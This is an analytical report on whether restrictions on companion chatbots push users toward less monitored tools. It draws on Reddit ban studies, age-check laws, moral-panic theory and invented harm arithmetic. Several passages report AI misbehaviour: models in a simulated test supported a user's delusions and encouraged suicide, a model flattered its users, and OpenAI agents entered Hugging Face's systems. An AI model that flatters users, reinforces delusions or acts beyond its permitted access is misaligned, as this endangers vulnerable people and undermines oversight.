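The best evidence on home use comes from r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own computers. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic, then closely read a sample of 134 posts and 2,270 comments to learn why members chose these models and what put them off.

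Privacy was one attraction. A member didn't want to send personal data to "some American company" that would profit from it, and another used a model in therapy and had to protect patients' confidentiality. But many reasons had little to do with monitoring. Members complained that companies changed their models without warning and broke software that depended on them. One member also calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) cost $20 in electricity at home, compared with $400 through the cheapest online service.

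Members also disliked the limits companies put on their chatbots. One compared a model weakened for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". Some wanted to write horror stories, and others wanted erotic role-play, which they defended as safer than ordinary pornography. These members resemble the Replika users who lost a feature in 2023, except that no company can take the feature away from them.

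Difficult setup and weaker performance kept people away from open models. Newcomers had to work through scattered software and complicated installation steps, which one called "a usability nightmare". Members generally found open models less capable than commercial ones, particularly in languages other than English. Suitable hardware can also be expensive. One member estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it cost less than paying OpenAI.

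These obstacles make it unlikely that a 14-year-old who lost access to Character.AI was running a private replacement within days. A companion site that opens in a browser is far easier to use. But the obstacles may have shrunk since the data end in January 2025, because software gets easier to use and models improve over time.

The study provides little evidence about fear of publicised harm, which was not among the main motives Lee and colleagues identified. It also can't show how many people moved to home models after a restriction. Its subjects were enthusiasts who wrote about their hobby, and most of the posts predate the lawsuits over teenage deaths. Home use is not by itself a sign of danger. A programmer who processes code with a home model uses a less monitored tool, but faces little of the risk that worries people about companion chatbots.

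### What happened after bans elsewhere online

Researchers have measured switching more directly on Reddit, where posts are public and they can follow accounts by username. In 2015, Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked fat people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum. In 2017, Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues used more than 100 million posts and comments to compare the forums' former members with similar users whom the ban had not affected. More of the former members' accounts than expected became inactive, and those who kept posting on Reddit reduced their hate speech by at least 80%. The other Reddit forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

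This is good evidence that the ban worked for Reddit, but much weaker evidence about the internet as a whole, because people who stopped posting on Reddit may now be posting on another site.

In June 2020, Reddit banned about 2,000 more forums. Lorenzo Cima and colleagues followed 17,000 affected users through 16 million comments over 14 months and found that 15.6% left Reddit. They used software to rate how abusive the comments were. Users who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, but about 5% of users became more than 70% more toxic.

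In a 2021 study, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked at two communities that set up their own websites when Reddit restricted or banned them, and compared their activity before and after the move. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and the other was r/Incels, for men who say they can't find a sexual partner. Both communities shrank, with fewer posts, active users and newcomers. But the language of the users who moved from r/The_Donald became more hostile and showed more signs of radicalisation, possibly because of the ban.

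Chatbot users could be more likely to move than these forum members because they don't need anyone to move with them, while a new forum is worth little unless other members join too. But someone who leaves Character.AI may have to start again with a character that remembers nothing, whereas forum members can bring their friends and shared jokes with them.

Laws on pornography offer a closer comparison because users can switch sites on their own. Since 2023, many US states have required pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Some sites complied or withdrew from those states, while others ignored the law. David Lang and colleagues (2025) used Google search data to compare states with and without these laws. As in the study of Italy's ChatGPT block, they used a synthetic control. They registered their plan in advance and repeated the analysis with many different settings to check that the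 result didn't depend on one convenient choice.

| Searches for | Change three months after a law took effect |
|---|---|
| The largest site that complied | down 51% |
| The largest site that did not comply | up 48.1% |
| VPNs | up 23.6% |

The percentages start from different totals, so they don't show that nearly everyone who gave up the complying site went to the other one. If each site had started with 100 searches, the complying site would have lost 51 and the other would have gained about 48, or 94% of the loss. If the other site had started with only 50, it would have gained about 24, or 47% of the loss. The percentages also measure searches rather than visits, and they include searches by adults as well as children.

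Still, this is the strongest evidence from outside AI that a restriction can send people to services that ignore it. But people's reasons for leaving are hard to separate. Adults could have stayed on the complying site by proving their age, where it still offered that choice. Some may have left because they didn't want to give a pornography site an identity document, which is closer to disliking being watched than to losing access. The age checks that companion chatbots have adopted could have the same effect on adults.

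### When a ban does more harm than it prevents

A ban can reduce harm even if some users move to a worse tool. Suppose that a share s of the excluded users move to a tool k times as risky, and that the rest stop using chatbots and come to no further harm from them. If harm among the excluded users was 1 before the ban, it is now:

harm after the ban = s × k

If 30% move to a tool that is twice as risky, harm falls to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 of its former level. If 60% move, it rises to 1.2. The figures here are invented, but they show how much depends on both quantities:

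| Share who move | Tool twice as risky | Tool 4 times as risky | Tool 10 times as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.0 |

A ban leaves total harm unchanged when s, the share of restricted users who switch to a riskier tool, equals 1/k, where k is how many times as risky that tool is. If the tool is 4 times as risky, that share is 25%. Whether a ban will backfire therefore depends on both s and k, and neither can be estimated from an example of a teenager who moved to a dangerous site.

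The formula leaves out users who evade the ban, as Kentucky alleges many children did at Character.AI. Suppose that 30% evade it and face the same risk as before, 30% move to a tool twice as risky, and 40% stop. Harm is then 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 of its level before the ban, compared with 0.6 in the earlier example, so the ban achieves much less.

It also assumes that stopping is harmless, which teenagers who relied on a chatbot for comfort would dispute. If losing the chatbot causes the 70% who stop a tenth of the old level of harm, the 0.6 becomes 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.67. The correction is small, but it would be larger for a user in crisis who had nobody else to talk to.

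A more important problem is that the people who move may have been at higher risk from the start. Heavy users have the strongest reason to find a replacement, and they may also be the most vulnerable. If the 30% who move had accounted for 60% of the harm, a tool twice as risky would raise total harm to at least 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its original level. Counting only how many users move could therefore make a harmful ban look successful, because it leaves out how much of the original harm they accounted for.

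Milder restrictions drive fewer people away but also protect fewer of them completely. Suppose that a provider adds time limits and stricter filters. Of its users, 95% stay and face 0.7 of the old risk, while 5% leave for a tool 4 times as risky:

0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.665 + 0.2 = 0.865

If a restriction cuts harm by 30% among the 95% of users who stay, and the other 5% move to a tool 4 times as risky as the original was before the restriction, total harm falls by 13.5%. If the other tool is 10 times as risky, total harm is 0.665 + 0.5 = 1.165 times its earlier level, a rise of 16.5%. Total harm stays the same if the other tool is about 6.7 times as risky.

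If the alternative tool is 4 times as risky, a complete ban would cause less harm than this milder restriction only if fewer than about 22% of the excluded users switched to it. Milder measures aren't always better, though. If the 5% who leave under the milder restriction were very vulnerable and had accounted for a fifth of the original harm, total harm would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.36 times its original level, because the added harm to them would outweigh the modest improvement for everyone else.

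### How much protection does a leaver lose?

The value of k depends partly on how well the monitored service protects people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. If that description is accurate, many users in danger get no timely help from a human reviewer, so they would lose little of that help by leaving.

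The size of the task makes this plausible. If a reviewer could judge 100 conversations a day, five days a week, OpenAI would need 2,400 reviewers to read just one conversation from each of the 1.2 million people in its weekly estimate of suicidal planning. OpenAI can reduce the load by letting software choose the most urgent cases, but then no reviewer sees the people the software misses.

A suicidal user who leaves ChatGPT today loses more protection than one who left before OpenAI began searching conversations for signs of distress.

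In another invented example, 100 users would come to harm without human reviewers. If the reviewers save 5 of them, losing the reviewers raises the number harmed from 95 to 100, so k is only about 1.05. If they save 50, k is 2. Most of the difference between two services may therefore come from something other than human review, mainly how the model answers.

A test by Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, suggests that this difference can be large. Pulitzer Center reports that he simulated a vulnerable user whose conversation became increasingly delusional, and tested how five leading models responded. Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro consistently supported the delusions and sometimes advised the user how to act on them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently safe and became more careful as the conversation grew more disturbing. When the simulated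 user raised suicide, Grok gave encouraging replies in four of five runs.

All five models came from large companies, so a user could greatly increase their risk without using an obscure companion site. In this test, someone who moved from GPT-4o to Claude would have reduced their risk, with a k below 1. The results come from a simulated user and don't measure real harm, and companies have since replaced or updated some of these models. Nicholls thought a newer version of Gemini seemed safer.

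Users don't always prefer the safer model, though. When OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with a less flattering successor in 2025, customers protested so strongly that the company restored the older model for paying subscribers. OpenAI kept some attached users for a few more months by continuing to offer GPT-4o, which Nicholls found dangerous. It retired the model in February 2026, and some users held a funeral.

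Someone who runs an ordinary open model at home loses the reviewers, the alerts to parents and any company to sue, but keeps whatever safety training the model's maker gave it. A user of a small companion site may lose that training too. On OpenCharacter, where some models would "pretty much say anything", the average user spent about 30 minutes a day and the top 1% spent three to four hours, according to Luong. Based on his total for the site's users, the top 1% would be about 1,000 people.

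## Where the comparison with Wilkins and Cohen holds and where it fails

Only the first three of the six steps in Wilkins's loop have fairly close counterparts in the events of 2024 to 2026.

| Step in Wilkins's loop | Nearest counterpart for chatbots | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The public becomes less tolerant | Officials, parents and companies become less tolerant of chatbot failures | Fair |
| More acts count as crimes | More conversations and breakdowns count as AI failures | Good |
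| Police and courts take more action | Companies restrict use, and states pass laws and sue | Good |
| Offenders lose contact with society and see themselves as outsiders | Users lose a monitored service or hide their use | Disputed |
| Outsiders group together and commit more crime | Users move to less monitored tools and come to more harm | Possible but unmeasured |
| The public becomes less tolerant still | New harm brings new coverage | Poor |

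The second step fits because more things now count as AI failures, such as a user's mental breakdown during heavy chatbot use. The first step is less certain, since Dubèl and colleagues found no lasting drop in Dutch opinion of ChatGPT in 2023. But alarm among officials and executives may be enough to start the loop, just as alarmed magistrates could impose harsher sentences whatever the public thought.

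### Who is the folk devil?

At Margate, the teenagers who caused the trouble were also the ones blamed and sentenced for it. When a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, however, journalists blame the chatbot or its maker, and a restriction then shuts out users who did nothing wrong.

Most of the news articles that Chung and colleagues coded put the main blame on the AI system or its maker, and none clearly put it on the person who was harmed.

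The label falls on a company, and companies don't respond as Wilkins's offenders do, by accepting the label and getting worse. Most of the articles with an entry for the company's response mentioned new safety measures or a change of policy. These announcements don't prove that the chatbots became safer, but they suggest improvement rather than decline. The closest example of a chatbot taking on its label is the hostility of later models towards Kevin Roose, if that hostility really came from coverage of Sydney.

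One group of users, people with AI partners, does carry a label and attract ridicule. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) felt ashamed after watching videos that mocked people like her. Another participant lied about using AI because many of his artist friends were strongly against it. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, describes members building a subculture with its own norms and answers to critics. This resembles Lemert's secondary deviation, in which people build a role around the label others give them.

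But having an AI partner is not in itself a chatbot failure. To show behavioural amplification, the study would have to find that embracing the identity led members to more harm, and it doesn't. Mockery may also have little to do with news of deaths.

### Other writers who have applied Cohen to AI

Most published comparisons are about AI in general. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that the alarm over AI looks like one of Cohen's panics but differs in two ways. The first is that the loudest warnings of catastrophe come from the leading AI companies' own chief executives, scientists and investors, whereas Cohen's alarmists were outsiders condemning somebody else. The second is that the target is an imagined, all-powerful machine rather than a marginalised group. They see the warnings as marketing, because saying a product could destroy civilisation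 implies that it is very powerful. They also think the warnings distract from present harms such as pollution, surveillance and the exploitation of workers.

This doesn't describe the chatbot deaths well. Parents, lawyers, reporters and state attorneys general raised the alarm about those, while Character.AI and OpenAI contested the claims in court. An executive may gain by calling a product dangerously powerful, but is unlikely to gain by admitting that it contributed to a 14-year-old's death.

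Even for catastrophic risk, a commercial motive doesn't make a warning false. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's real systems in July 2026. Luccioni and LaCroix object that calling the agents "rogue" presented a corporate security failure as a quirk of the technology. Their complaint is fair, but a company can be careless with a system that is also dangerous.

Wilkins and Cohen's argument about language is more useful here. They point out that "AI" covers many unrelated systems, and that treating it as a single agent hides the people who made the decisions. Chung and colleagues' sample gives this some support, since articles blamed the AI's behaviour more than five times as often as they blamed the company or its design choices. Lawsuits draw attention back to companies by naming them as defendants.

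José Picardo, an education consultant, also noticed that some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the people building it. One section of his *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic* (Picardo, 2026) is headed "A panic without a face". He writes about schools, and says his case rests on historical comparison and his own conversations there. The phrase fits worries about homework better than it fits the chatbot deaths, because the victims' faces are well known. The newspapers Cohen studied, however, printed pictures of culprits.

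Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* compares Megan Garcia's suit with earlier suits that blamed suicides on the musician Ozzy Osbourne, the band Judas Priest, Netflix and the makers of the game *EverQuest*. Those suits generally failed, partly because courts protected the works as free speech and partly because the families couldn't prove that a song or a show had caused a death.

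The essay's best evidence of distortion is a line from Sewell Setzer's chats that many reports quoted as encouragement to die. In the same reply, the character also pleaded with him not to consider it. Leaving that out is the kind of selective reporting Cohen found in 1964. The essay is less convincing when it treats the boy's final exchange as probably innocent role-play, which is hard to establish from the words alone. It also concedes that the chatbot failed to warn anyone, a fault that nobody could attribute to a record.

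Truthdig's *Where's a Moral Panic When You Need One?* argues that there has been too little alarm. It jokes that a boy would have had to buy an Osbourne album and play it backwards to hear the supposed message. A chatbot takes no such effort and replies to whatever the user has just written, so the failure of the earlier suits is weak evidence that alarm about chatbots is mistaken too.

Whether the alarm over AI failures counts as a moral panic depends on how common the harm is, which nobody knows. Greco and Brown, in *The Last Moral Panic*, define a moral panic as collective behaviour that aims to correct a problem but rests on an irrational belief that exaggerates the threat. Watters, in *Moral Panic, Moral Imagination*, observes that people also use the term to police cultural and political boundaries. Calling the alarm a panic can correct a misleading headline, but it can just as easily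 dismiss a grieving parent.

Amy Orben's 2020 theory of technology panics may fit better than Cohen's. Orben, a psychologist whose work Dubèl and colleagues used, described a cycle in which worry about a new technology builds up, politicians fund research, and researchers start from scratch instead of building on studies of older technologies. Then a newer technology arrives and the worry starts again. The cycle doesn't require the alarm to make anyone behave worse. It describes the series of lawsuits from Osbourne to Character.AI quite well, but it doesn't cover where users go when they lose a product.

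### Changing supplier instead of changing identity

After Clacton, police and campsite owners treated teenagers as suspects because of their age. A Mod could leave his anorak at home, but he would still be a teenager wherever he went.

A chatbot user can open another service in minutes. The company can also change the behavior people object to, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update for every user within days. Neither was possible in the case of the teenagers at Margate, so a reaction to chatbot failures could increase harm in a different way.

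In Wilkins's account, the reaction changes the offender's identity, which leads to more offences. When a user switches services, the reaction can increase harm without changing the user. Suppose a teenager writes to a chatbot about dark moods 100 times a year and gets 2 dangerous replies on the monitored service, but would get 10 on a small companion site. Switching would give the teenager five times as many dangerous replies, even with the same moods and messages.

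This kind of amplification can start much faster, because switching sites doesn't take months of arrests and court appearances. It is also easier to reverse, since a user can return to the safer service the next day if the service allows it, while a conviction stays with a person for years. Switching can also reduce harm, because some large services respond to people in crisis better than others.

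### How harm could rise while coverage falls

Wilkins's loop repeats because more crime makes the public even less tolerant. In Cohen's version, trouble at one resort brought reporters to the next. But harm on a small companion site may never reach a reporter. The owner may keep no count of dangerous conversations and have little money to pay damages, so a lawyer has little reason to sue. If the model runs at home, a family might still find the chats on the computer, but there would be no company records to request and perhaps no company to sue.

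That matters because so much of the news about chatbot harm comes from lawsuits.

In an invented example, a monitored service with 100 million users has 1,000 harms a year, and journalists report 1 in 20. A restriction then drives out 10 million users who had accounted for 400 of the harms. They move to small sites where they are twice as likely to be harmed and journalists report only 1 harm in 200. Total harms rise from 1,000 to 1,400 a year, while reported harms fall from 50 to 34.

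| | Harms | Share reported | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: monitored service | 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 50 |
| After: monitored service | 600 | 1 in 20 | 30 |
| After: small sites | 800 | 1 in 200 | 4 |
| After: total | 1,400 | | 34 |

Harm has risen by 40%, but the number of stories has fallen by about a third. The monitored service also looks safer. Its riskiest users have left, so its rate drops from 1 in 100,000 users to 1 in 150,000 even though its answers have not improved. Officials might conclude that the restriction worked and extend it to other services.

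None of the articles in Chung and colleagues' news sample clearly concerned a small independent site, which is consistent with this. But their search terms favoured ChatGPT and Character.AI, and both have far more users than any small site, so there may just have been few cases to find.

Harm on less monitored tools could still feed back into press coverage in two ways. Reporters can look for it, as the Bureau of Investigative Journalism did when it examined dozens of small platforms. A death linked to an obscure site could also produce headlines about "AI chatbots" in general, much as a stabbing in Birmingham became a story about Mods. Parents and lawmakers might then tighten the rules on ChatGPT, which had nothing to do with the death, and more users would leave it. In that case, the vagueness that worries Luccioni and LaCroix would cause practical harm.

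### Is switching a form of isolation?

A defender of Wilkins could reply that switching to a less monitored tool is a new form of his mechanism. The important part of his fourth step is offenders' loss of contact with people who might have restrained them, and a monitored service provides some of that contact. A teenager who leaves it may lose the crisis message, the alert to a parent and the human reviewer. The marijuana smokers Jock Young studied in Notting Hill became more secretive under police pressure, and people who move their chats to an unmonitored site are also harder to reach.

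Interviews with companion users give this argument some support. As participants in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) drew more public interest, they came to prefer private or invite-only forums because they expected harassment on public ones such as Reddit. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), participants who noticed harms kept using their companions and explained the harms to themselves. Stigma affected what they told others and whom they told. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* warns that users who fear the label "delusional" may avoid talking to relatives and doctors, who are well placed to notice trouble early.

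Wilkins expected outsiders who grouped together to make one another worse, but *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) found that other users could have a steadying influence. They offered outside views, which partly made up for the closed exchange between a person and a chatbot. A user keeps the company of other users after retreating to a private forum, but loses it if driven out of such groups. In a post quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI*, someone told harassers that people were already leaving. Any harm from isolation here may come from groups breaking up, whereas in Wilkins's loop it came from groups forming.

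For most users who lose access, the evidence favours the simpler explanation that they move to another service. The teenagers who filled Reddit threads after Character.AI's ban were asking for a similar product. When US states required age checks for pornography, searches for a site that ignored the law rose within three months, and nothing suggests that the people searching had first come to see themselves as outcasts. Isolation better explains the behaviour of a smaller group, people who are deeply attached to an AI companion and already hide it. The evidence for this comes from interviews with volunteers, and none of these studies measured whether secrecy led to more harm.

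Neither explanation has evidence for the last link, that harm where users end up leads to coverage that drives out more users. A single push from a safer service to a riskier one can raise harm without causing further pushes, as in a loop where g is well below 1.

Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by following users after a restriction. If the service matters most, harm should vary with the new service and fall when users return to a safer one. If isolation matters most, harm should grow the longer users hide their use, even when the new service is as safe as the old one.

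### Remedies and their weak points

Some remedies make sense under either explanation because they address the alarm that starts the process. A news story about a death could give the number of users and the best estimate of the rate. It could also name the exact product, as Luccioni and LaCroix recommend for all discussion of AI. Freethink suggests agreeing in advance on what evidence would show that chatbots harm young people, so that neither side can change the standard later.

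Companies supply the denominators and can choose the one that makes a harm look rarest. If only one company publishes a figure, people will apply it to every other chatbot, as researchers have already done with OpenAI's estimates. Luccioni and LaCroix describe the same problem with AI's environmental impact, where the same inaccurate numbers keep circulating because of a lack of disclosure. We also don't know whether a denominator would change what readers believe.

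Systematic recording would depend less on news and lawsuits. Chung and colleagues call for formal safety monitoring and compare early news reports to the first signals of a drug's side effects. A psychiatric clinic could ask every new patient about chatbots and record which service they used. This would include small sites and models run on home computers, which company figures miss. But patients who fear ridicule may not answer honestly, so the isolation argument matters in practice here. Recorded cases would also jump when clinics began asking, and newspapers might report the increase as an epidemic.

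If the main danger is that users move to less monitored tools, rules should bind small sites as well as large ones. California's companion chatbot law formally covers both already, but it is harder to enforce when one developer works in Paris and another in Romania, and no such rule makes it possible to supervise a model running on a user's own computer. Compliance costs could also close small sites and leave the market to the largest companies, a risk Luccioni and LaCroix see in strict licensing. Some users of the closed sites would then look for something even harder to monitor.

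JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, was studying two chatbot bills when it wrote its *Supplementary Report* (2026). The report favours rules about design features rather than content. For example, a rule against making users feel guilty for leaving would let a site keep its characters and most of its customers.

Restrictions mild enough that few users leave would help under both explanations. They would keep people on a service that can detect a crisis and, if isolation matters, in contact with somebody who might help. Doctors and journalists could support this by discussing attachment to a chatbot without treating it as an illness. But a mild restriction leaves some of the original danger, and the few who leave may be the most vulnerable. Freethink also points out that many users act out emotional crises in role-play, so a chatbot that raised an alarm each time would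 waste emergency services' time and probably annoy users into leaving.

Nobody knows in advance how strict a law should be, so JCOTS recommends reviewing a law's effects after it passes. Luccioni and LaCroix cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as an example of rules that countries amended as regular scientific assessments came in. A review of a chatbot law could find displaced harm only if someone had begun counting users and harms at both small and large sites before the law took effect.
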